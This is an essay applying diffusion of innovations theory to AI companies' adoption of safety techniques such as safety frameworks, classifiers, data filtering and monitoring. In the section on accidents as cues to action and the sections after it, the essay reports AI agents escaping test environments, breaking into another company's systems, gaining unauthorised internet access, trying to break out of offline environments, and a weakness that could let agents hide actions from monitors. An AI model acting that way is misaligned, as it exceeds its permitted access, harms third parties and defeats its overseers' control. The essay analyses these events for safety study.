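# Diffusion of innovations theory and the adoption of AI safety techniques

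## What diffusion theory claims, and what it means to adopt a safety technique

Diffusion of innovations is a sociological theory of how new ideas, practices and objects spread through a population, and why some stall. The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave it its general form in a 1962 book that combined research on farmers, doctors and schools. The theory's central claim is that the spread of a good practice depends heavily on how potential adopters see it, what their peers tell them about it, and who has the power to decide, as well as on its merits.

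The claim matters for AI safety because a safety technique reduces harm only where somebody uses it. But Rogers was not writing about AI companies, and nobody appears to have tested his theory directly on AI safety techniques. Matching his concepts to the behaviour of AI companies is therefore a matter of interpretation, and some of the concepts fit only loosely.

### From seed corn to a general theory

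The founding study examined how Iowa farmers adopted hybrid seed corn, which went on sale there in the late 1920s. The hybrid yielded 20 percent more than the open-pollinated varieties it replaced, according to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*. It also stood up better to drought, but it lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers who switched had to buy new seed every year. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at the university, noticed how quickly farmers were switching. The state's Agricultural Experiment Station paid for a survey, hoping to learn how to spread later farm innovations, and Ryan's assistant Neal Gross interviewed the farmers of two communities.

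Ryan and Gross (1943) published the results in *Rural Sociology*, and Rogers (2003) retells them in detail in the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*. Of 259 farmers, all but two adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, but 40 percent had by 1936. On average, a farmer decided to adopt the seed about nine years after first hearing of it. Three or four years passed between his first trial plot, usually about an acre, and the decision to plant nothing else. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they most often said their neighbours had persuaded them. Ryan and Gross called the overall change extremely rapid in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, though some farmers used the seed ten years or more before others did.

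Ryan and Gross thought the seed had spread like a snowball, with each success on one farm giving the next farmer a reason to try it. Rogers agreed, but pointed out that they had never asked farmers whom they had learned from, so the survey doesn't show who influenced whom. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* argues instead that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936. On this view, early adoption owed more to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Wallace, who had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it, and the droughts of the mid-1930s brought in the later adopters. The two accounts can both be partly right, since salesmen also appear in the survey. But the theory's best-known case is weaker evidence for neighbours' influence than its fame suggests.

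Rogers noticed that researchers in separate fields kept finding the same things. Rural sociologists studying seed and weed spray and education researchers studying new teaching methods both found a similar curve of adoption over time. In his 1962 book, he proposed one general model for all these fields. By 2003 he counted more than 5,200 diffusion studies since the Iowa study.

### The elements, the curve and the attributes

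Rogers defines diffusion as a process with four elements: an innovation, the channels through which people communicate it, the time over which they do so, and the social system they belong to.

An innovation is an idea, practice or object that the potential adopter perceives as new, even if it is old elsewhere. A communication channel is how a message gets from one party to another. Mass media are good at making people aware of an innovation, and conversation with peers is better at persuading them. Time matters because each adopter moves from first knowledge to a decision and then to use, some adopt earlier than others (Rogers sorts them from "innovators" to "laggards"), and the whole system adopts at a measurable speed. A social system is a set of interrelated units that work on a common problem towards a common goal. Companies that compete to sell AI models fit this definition only roughly,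 although they share research and make joint promises to governments.

Plot the cumulative share of adopters against time and the result is usually an S: a slow start, a steep middle, and a flat top once few people remain to convert. Rogers puts the take-off at roughly 10 to 20 percent adoption, the point at which personal networks begin to carry the innovation. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic,

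dF/dt = bF(1 − F),

where F is the share that has already adopted and b sets the pace. New adoptions come from contact between those who have the innovation (F) and those who lack it (1 − F), so growth is slow when either group is small and fastest when each is half the population.

The Iowa figures allow a rough check. A logistic curve through 10 percent in 1933 and 40 percent in 1936 has a b of about 0.6 a year and predicts 93 percent adoption by 1941, but the survey found 99 percent. The last farmers adopted somewhat faster than simple contagion would predict, which is consistent with the drought explanation, though one small sample cannot settle it. In any case, an S-curve is weak evidence of word of mouth, because a falling price or a new law can produce the same shape.

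Why is the curve steep for one innovation and almost flat for another? Rogers's answer rests mainly on five attributes, all of them judged from the adopter's side:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's values, past practice and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- Trialability is how far the adopter can try it on a small scale before committing.
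- Observability is how visible its results are to others.

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four attributes speed it up. Rogers considered relative advantage and compatibility the most important, but the evidence for that ranking needs to be examined separately.

### Who makes the decision

A farmer could buy hybrid seed whatever his neighbours did. Rogers calls this an optional decision, one that each adopter makes separately. In a collective decision, the members of a system choose by consensus, and all of them usually have to conform. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or expertise choose for everyone else.

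The frontier safety framework has passed through the first two kinds of decision. It is a policy in which a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability) publicly ties its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities that its models reach. Several companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Those were optional decisions. Then, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed together to publish frameworks, as recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, dated 21 May 2024. Four more companies signed later. The Seoul agreement is the closest AI safety has come to a collective decision among developers, but it is a weak example because nobody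 could compel a signatory to conform.

Authority decisions are easiest to find inside a company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies. The index's panel urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Where executives hold that power, they make the final decision on how to act on safety test results, rather than the staff who run the tests.

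The type of decision can change over the life of an innovation, as Rogers shows with seat belts. American car owners at first chose and paid for seat belts themselves. A 1966 law put belts in every new car, which Rogers counts as a collective decision because Congress made it. A 1974 law required a mechanism that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress reversed it after a year. Frontier safety frameworks may be partway through a similar change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and finds that the modest ones, which mirror what industry already did, became law, while the most demanding failed. Rogers thought authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, but he warned that people may find ways around them during implementation.

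### Who adopts, and what there is to adopt

The adopter in Iowa was a farmer, but the adopter of an AI safety technique may be a frontier developer, a single team inside one, or a firm that builds products on another company's model. A team can run a test for years while the rest of its company ignores it. A downstream firm can add safeguards that the developer never supplied. The French developer Mistral releases its models' weights, the trained parameters that determine what a model does, and told Axios that this lets its business customers build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral did not say how many customers do so. The downstream choice is often what Rogers calls a contingent decision, one that becomes possible only after someone else's decision. For example, a firm can switch on a developer's content filter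 only if the developer has built one.

Measured adoption also depends on which companies are counted as potential adopters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises that the White House first secured in 2023, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but these zeros may overstate how many companies failed to adopt the technique. Wang and colleagues note that the promise suits some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models, so it is somewhat unfair to count them as non-adopters. A zero also means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company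 may guard its weights well without disclosing it.

The techniques differ as much as the adopters do, and it helps to sort them by what the adopter has to change.

| Kind of technique | Examples | What full use would require |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer | The developer trains every relevant model this way |
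| Tests | Dangerous-capability evaluations; red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | The developer tests each relevant model before release |
| Deployment safeguards | Classifiers that block harmful requests; watermarks in generated images | The safeguard runs in every product that gives access to the model |
| Documents | Model cards and system cards, which state the uses, tests and limits of a model or a deployed system | The developer publishes one with every relevant release |
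| Policies | Frontier safety frameworks; protection for whistleblowers | The company follows the policy when doing so is costly |

The rows overlap. A frontier safety framework, for example, is a policy, but it also calls for tests and safeguards and is published as a document. Rogers calls such a bundle a technology cluster, and he criticised his own field for studying each innovation as though it spread independently of the others. An adopter of a cluster can keep the name and most of the parts while dropping an important one.

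### Four meanings of "adopted"

While interviewing Iowa farmers for his doctorate in 1954, Rogers asked one man about a new weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it, and Rogers ticked the box marked "adopter". Rogers later told the story as a criticism of himself, because the tick left out everything interesting about the farmer's answer.

Rogers's formal definition is stricter than the box. Adoption means deciding that full use of the innovation is the best option available, and discontinuance means later deciding to drop it. In talk about AI safety, "adopted" can mean at least four things. A company may have announced a technique. It may have tried it, say on one model or in one product, which is the equivalent of the farmer's acre. It may use it on every model that poses the risk the technique addresses, which comes closest to Rogers's full use. Or it may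 still be using it two years later, after new models, new competitors and perhaps new management. The two-year cutoff is arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary because a single count in the launch month would miss discontinuance.

How far frontier safety frameworks have spread depends on whether adoption means promising one or publishing one. Twenty companies have promised one, counting the later signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists twelve signatories that had published a framework and six that had not. The other two were partial cases: IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

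No figure exists for full use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. The frameworks also scored low on their written content. The median was about 18 percent, a third of the 54 percent a company would score if it copied every leading practice of its peers.

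A fourth way to judge adoption is by whether it lasts. Under the Seoul commitments, as the law firm Freshfields summarises them, each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds that the company itself had set. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause when their models approached such limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is not neutral, and Axios notes that several members of its grading panel share its worries about advanced AI, but anyone can compare the earlier and later versions of the published policies. All four companies still publish and update their frameworks, so they count as continuing adopters if adoption means having a framework, but not if it means keeping the pause pledge at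 full strength.

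## Relative advantage, and why prevention is hard to sell

A company can measure the delayed releases and lost sales that result from a pledge to pause. In return, it gets a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Most AI safety techniques involve a similar trade, and diffusion research offers an explanation of why people so often reject it.

### Better for whom?

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers counts prestige, comfort, saved effort and how soon the reward arrives as part of relative advantage, along with profit. Relative advantage depends on the adopter's perception, so even a technique that works well has little of it for a company whose managers doubt that the danger is real.

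Relative advantage also counts only the benefits to the adopter. An Iowa farmer who planted hybrid corn sold the larger harvest himself. A developer that stops its model from helping someone build a weapon mostly protects strangers, who pay it nothing. Its managers may care about those strangers and give some weight to protecting them, but the developer's private gain can still be far smaller than society's. A technique can therefore be well worth having for society and still look like a pure expense to the company that would have to install it.

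### Rewards that come late or cannot be seen

Rogers calls an innovation preventive if people adopt it now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002), a paper on addiction, argues that such innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the rewards are delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) extends the point to low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance, and contrasts them with the many innovations that immediately give people more of something they want. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) treats the measures that stop HIV transmission the same way.

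Rogers's 2003 book adds that the reward for prevention is a non-event as well as being delayed. A household with a burglar alarm and no burglary can't tell whether the alarm deterred anyone. The farmer could compare his trial acre with the field next to it, but the household has no second house without an alarm to use as a comparison.

These generalisations come mostly from campaigns aimed at individuals, and companies may behave differently. A company can employ people to estimate risks and can budget for a loss that has not happened yet. How much this helps depends on how good the estimates are.

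Suppose a technique cuts a developer's yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The figures are invented, but they show the difficulty. In expectation, the technique is worth

(0.02 − 0.01) × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000 a year.

That is the value to someone who is risk-neutral and would bear the whole loss. A developer might pay more if the loss would bankrupt it. A developer that would bear only a fifth of the loss, with the public bearing the rest, gains $2 million a year. At a price of $5 million a year, the technique is worth buying for society but not for that developer.

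Now suppose a sceptical manager asks for proof that the technique works. The obvious study would compare developers that use it with developers that don't, and count losses. By convention, such a study accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (its significance level) and aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that does exist (its power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with 1.96 and 0.84 as the values for those two choices, gives the number of developer-years needed in each group:

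n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

With five developers in each group, the study would take about 460 years. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but the models change every few months.

A single developer's experience is even less informative. Without the technique, a developer has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a loss (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). With it, the chance is 90 percent. A manager should therefore expect ten years without a loss either way, and one who concludes that the technique was unnecessary will rarely see evidence to the contrary.

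Smaller incidents are easier to learn from. If a minor kind of failure affects half of developers each year without the technique and a quarter with it, the same formula gives a required sample of only about 55 developer-years in each group. This is a good reason to record near misses and run deliberate tests. But it works only if the minor failures have the same causes as the disasters, and that link needs a separate argument.

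### The alignment tax, and how engineers lower it

Developers can see what they give up to use a safety technique, while its benefit stays hidden. AI researchers call this loss of capability, speed or money the alignment tax. It includes computing power, staff time, delay, and harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses. Its size depends partly on whether rivals accept the same losses.

Relative advantage is a comparison, so reducing a technique's drawbacks can help it spread even if nobody learns anything new about its benefits. Constitutional classifiers are an unusually well-documented case. They are separate models that screen users' requests to an AI system and its answers, and block material that could help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

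*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions of a safeguard. The first, a prototype, withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts by paid testers to find a general way round it, but it refused far too many harmless requests. The second was designed for practical use. In automated tests, a model guarded by it refused more than 95 percent of attempts to extract forbidden material, against 14 percent for the unguarded model. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the first version, while the acceptable running cost and refusal rate were measured on the second, which makes the 2025 result a little less impressive than it first appears.

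A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper design. They also rebuilt the older one for comparison.

| Measure | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Added running cost, as Anthropic published it | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic, as published | up 0.38 points | 0.05% of queries |
| Cost in the side-by-side comparison (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
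| Refusals in the side-by-side comparison | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The lower rows are the fairer comparison. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05. Against the rebuilt older system, the drop is about a third. The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction in compute is also measured against a less favorable baseline, an experimental design that used 50 percent more compute than the older system. Against the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still very large.

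Most of the compute saving comes from examining only a few conversations closely. The 2025 system ran two language models as classifiers on all traffic, one for requests and one for answers. The 2026 system begins with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Because a high probe score triggers a second check rather than an immediate refusal, engineers can make the probe overly sensitive without annoying many users.

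The arithmetic is simple. Let S be the cost of running the second classifier on one conversation, f the cost of the first stage, and r the share of conversations that go on to the second. The average cost is

f + rS.

An intermediate design used a small language model as its first stage, with f at about a third of S and r at about 10 percent, for an average of 0.43S. With the probe, f is close to zero and r is about 5.5 percent, for an average of 0.055S, which is consistent with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The intermediate design refused slightly fewer queries (0.036 percent), so the engineers accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for much less computing.

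It is less certain that the cheaper system is also safer, because rare failures are hard to count even in a laboratory. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design, and one in 198,000 queries to the newest. At the older rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 queries on average, but they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. All the authors worked at Anthropic. The refusal figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores real traffic without blocking it.

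The two papers also show how a developer's judgement of the same overhead can change. Sharma and colleagues presented an overhead of 23.7 percent as compatible with practical deployment. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that it had limited the system's viability. By then they had a method with lower overhead to compare it with.

Low overhead doesn't guarantee full use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's own disclosure, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The version with 23.7 percent overhead was the published state of the art for most of that time, but the overhead may have had nothing to do with the gap.

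### Accidents as cues to action

People can approve of a preventive innovation for years without adopting it. Rogers uses the term "cue to action" for an event that turns a favourable attitude into adoption. For instance, a flood in the next valley might prompt a household to buy the insurance it had always meant to get.

AI companies had such an event in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

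An event is a "cue to action" only if a company already favoured a practice, had not fully adopted it, and then adopted it because of the event. OpenAI clearly meets the first two conditions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company already used automated systems to monitor its models' reasoning and actions, but only in the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and its main runs of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success). The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

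After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required stronger isolation for code that models write and halted some training for two weeks. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the work it covers. Cunningham and colleagues considered a similar overhead a handicap, although OpenAI's figure covers internal research, not customers' traffic.

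The third condition, that the event caused the change, is harder to establish. OpenAI says it acted because of both the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The timing helps to separate these reasons. OpenAI paused the riskiest research work immediately after the incident, which looks like a response to a cue. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after 7 August, when it concluded that the model might cross the "Critical" threshold in its own safety framework. That step looks like following a rule it had written earlier.

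Some warnings didn't work as cues. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and admits that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI now says that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response, and it has written clearer rules on who must react and who can stop a run. Rogers's concept doesn't specify in advance which events will count as cues. OpenAI changed its policy in response to the incident that harmed another company and became public, but one case can't show that harm or publicity is necessary.

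At Anthropic, the first cue was a competitor's accident. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar dates the start of that investigation to 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and complains that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

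Anthropic then paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, including checking before each test that the environment is cut off from the internet.

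Some of the changes in Anthropic's report predate the July incidents. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for defects. It had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this earlier effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. As a cue, the July incidents therefore explain the changes to evaluations better than they explain the general tightening of security, which was already well under way.

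### Did the changes last?

The pauses ended, as both companies had intended. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning, though it kept some high-risk training environments out of use until staff could review them or a better classifier was ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August under the new requirements but still held back some smaller runs. A better test of adoption than the pauses is whether the companies kept the monitoring and isolation in place after work resumed.

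OpenAI has kept its safeguards so far, despite embarrassing failures. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused its most advanced training again. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments that the company's strongest models had tried to break out of. By then, OpenAI had made its safeguards stricter than they were in August rather than discontinuing them.

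Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

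Anthropic's follow-up is also mixed. It added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents and agreed to an independent investigation by METR with wide access to records and staff. In a simulated version of the worst incident, its newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for the model originally involved. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world.

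Three months is too short to show lasting adoption, and the September escape acted as a second cue during that time, before the first could fade. Two years without an incident would be a harder test, because every budget would still show the 20 percent overhead but not the accidents it prevented.

### Does safety pay for itself?

A sceptic could reply that this argument exaggerates the conflict between safety and profit. Customers avoid unreliable products, courts make companies pay for harm, and a scandal can ruin a reputation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread partly because it made models more pleasant to use. In the worked example, a developer that bears a fifth of the loss gains $2 million from a technique that costs $5 million. If it also brings in $3 million a year from customers who value safety, the developer breaks even.

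The July incidents partly support this reply. OpenAI says the new security work caused great cost and delay to its research, so OpenAI bore some of the damage from the accident. A developer therefore has good selfish reasons to stop its agents from operating uncontrolled in its own computers. Both companies tightened their safeguards within weeks. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described a broader shift in how the labs think about scaling up safely.

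The evidence on liability is thinner. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 asking for more details of the incident, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. These demands for information may lead to penalties, and even the prospect of penalties can change a company's calculations, but the demands don't show that developers can expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. The incidents also don't show that customers left or that insurers raised their prices.

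A developer's own incentive to adopt safety techniques therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm they prevent. It is strongest for failures that customers notice or that damage the developer's own systems, and weakest for rare catastrophes that would mostly hurt third parties and could cost more than everything the company owns.

Customers and insurers can't tell a developer with a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident from one with a 2 percent risk by looking at their accident records, so they have to rely on visible evidence such as published policies, test results and outside reviews. Rogers warned that incentives can increase the number of adopters while lowering the quality of adoption decisions. A developer that expects a reward for looking safe has reason to adopt the visible parts of a safety technique first.

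## Compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability

Besides relative advantage, Rogers lists four attributes: compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability. All four depend on how the adopter sees the innovation, so a safety technique can rate well with one company and badly with another.

### Compatibility

Compatibility, or fit with the adopter's values, past experiences and needs, is easy to confuse with relative advantage, because a practice that fits badly is usually harder to install. Rogers describes a health worker who spent two years urging the families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. Boiling would have greatly reduced typhoid, but she persuaded only eleven of two hundred families. By local custom only the sick drank boiled water, so a healthy person who drank it would have been acting like an invalid. One woman boiled hers every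 morning, but only because she considered herself ill.

The case isn't purely one of incompatibility, since many villagers also doubted that germs could hurt them. A useful test for incompatibility is whether potential adopters would still object if the innovation were free and its benefits certain.

A developer can apply the same test to two ways of stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Refusal training teaches a finished model to turn down dangerous requests. The other method removes hazardous material from the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

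O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Their filter first uses a simple program to check each document for 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had picked out of papers on potentially dangerous biology. The program keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms and flags the rest, which make up 8 to 9 percent of the total. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then decides which flagged documents to keep. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document.

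Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model. This share should fall for larger models, because training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, while the filter's compute depends only on the amount of text. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the filter would need about 0.08 percent of the training compute, so compute is a poor reason to reject filtering.

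The strictest filter worked fairly well. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25 percent, fell from 43 to 35 percent in a multiple-choice format and from 36 to 24 percent in a format that hid the alternative answers. The average score on four general tests fell by only half a percentage point.

The filtered models also resisted tampering better. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a little extra training usually undoes safeguards that a developer added after pre-training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, more than ten times what the comparison safeguards withstood. That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing needed would not deter a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the right texts would be harder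 to get, and note that the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The results have two important limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it, for example in a passage that a search tool had found. And the experiment compared filtering with forms of "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, so it doesn't directly compare filtering with refusal training.

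Refusal training fits developers' existing work better than intervening in pre-training does. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, divides a developer's control over a model into pre-training data, later training, and safeguards at the time of use, and calls intervention in pre-training the most effortful. Developers already train models to follow instructions after pre-training, and refusal training adds more examples of the same kind. If the model refuses too much or too little, staff can change the examples and train again.

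A developer has to get the filter right before starting an expensive pre-training run. If the filter lets too much through, the developer must repeat the run or rely on other safeguards. Material removed by mistake has to be taught later or supplied in the prompt. Over-removal is a realistic worry. On a test set that included ordinary web documents, only 44 percent of what O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught was on the target subject, so they added the classifier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering "deceptively difficult", partly because internet text is in so many languages.

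But the difference in fit is smaller than it first appears, because developers already filter their pre-training data for other reasons. They remove duplicates, adult content and personal information, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs use basic filtering for safety too. A filter for hazardous biology adds a step to a process that data engineers know well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that filtered out sexual content and personal data but left filters tailored to individual harms for future models. To make the model behave safely, the developer trained a separate copy on safety data, then merged its behaviour with that of a copy trained for general capability. This probably helps safety training fit in, because the safety team can work without disturbing the main training run.

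Fit also depends on the adopter's needs and the harm it wants to prevent. A developer that publishes its weights can't stop users from training the refusals away, so filtering meets a need that refusal training does not. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and has less need for a tamper-resistant model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to help with virology but not to be abusive.

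Filtering can conflict with a developer's values even when it is easy to implement. *Position* warns that whoever controls the data can use the same methods to suppress information of their choosing. A developer committed to open access to knowledge might object to this even if the filter were cheap and accurate.

A stronger technique may fit a developer's existing pipeline even less well. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting such text during pre-training. In models with one billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The method changes the training process as well as the data, so a developer would have to alter the most expensive part of its pipeline.

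### Complexity

Complexity is how hard an innovation seems to understand and use. It differs from compatibility, although both can stop the same person from adopting. Boiling water is easy, but the reason for it was hard to grasp in Los Molinas. Rogers describes a villager who asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person. A better explanation of germs might have answered her, but it would not have changed what her neighbours thought of healthy people who drank boiled water.

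The difficulty that matters is the user's, which can be very different from the inventor's. An Iowa farmer could plant hybrid corn without knowing how to breed it. O'Brien and colleagues had to build a word list, label documents and train a classifier, but they published their filtering code, so the next developer has less to work out. A firm that downloads one of their models trained on filtered data doesn't have to do any filtering itself.

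The idea of red-teaming is easy to understand: testers try to make a system misbehave. Doing it is harder, because a tester has to decide which harms to look for, think of attacks and judge the results. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), a product manager said that many people don't know what to test or why they need to.

The researchers also surveyed 303 people in product management who use generative AI at work. Of these, 42.6 percent had taken training in responsible or ethical AI, but only 14.2 percent had done adversarial testing or red-teaming. About 77 percent said they or their team struggled with uncertainty about what responsible use looks like.

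This gap is what one would expect if complexity held testing back. But Smith and colleagues report no ratings of how difficult people found either practice, and several other explanations are at least as plausible:

- Many respondents may have had nothing to test. The survey accepted people who merely used a chatbot at work, and only about half described themselves as product managers. Almost a quarter worked in product marketing.
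- Testing may have been somebody else's job. A company can test its products thoroughly while most of its product managers never take part, and some interviewees at larger companies assumed that another team had dealt with safety.
- An employer can put everyone through a course without delaying a product. Testing can delay a launch, and one interviewee said that promotions depended heavily on shipping.
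- Nearly half of respondents reported a lack of resources or tools, which is a matter of cost more than of understanding.

Company policy seems to matter a good deal. The odds that a respondent had done adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. The ratio of testing rates is smaller than the odds ratio. If 5 percent of people test without a policy, for example, an odds ratio of 14.4 implies that about 43 percent test with one, which is between eight and nine times the rate. Companies with riskier products may also be more likely both to write a policy and to test, so the policy need not be the cause. If it is, a product manager's own view of the difficulty may matter less than the company's instructions.

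A fairer test of complexity would include only teams that ship AI products and ask whether anyone on the team had tested those products. The existing survey, which Google funded, relies on self-reports and mainly shows that more individuals receive training than do testing.

### Trialability

The Iowa farmers could try hybrid corn on an acre before committing the whole farm. Trialability is separate from complexity, because a simple technique can still be hard to try. A filter that searches training documents for a list of words is very simple software, but to learn how it affects a model, a developer has to pre-train a new model on the filtered data.

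The developer can start with a small model, but then has to guess whether the result will hold for a large one. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future research, though they made trials easier for others by releasing their filtered and unfiltered models. Refusal training is much easier to try, because a developer can apply it to a copy of a finished model and discard the copy if the results are poor.

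Safety tests have also become easy to try. Testing a language model takes a lot of software to send it prompts, give it tools, record what it does and score the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, provides this software in a free framework called *Inspect*. With Inspect, a developer can run one small test on a model it already has before deciding whether to do more.

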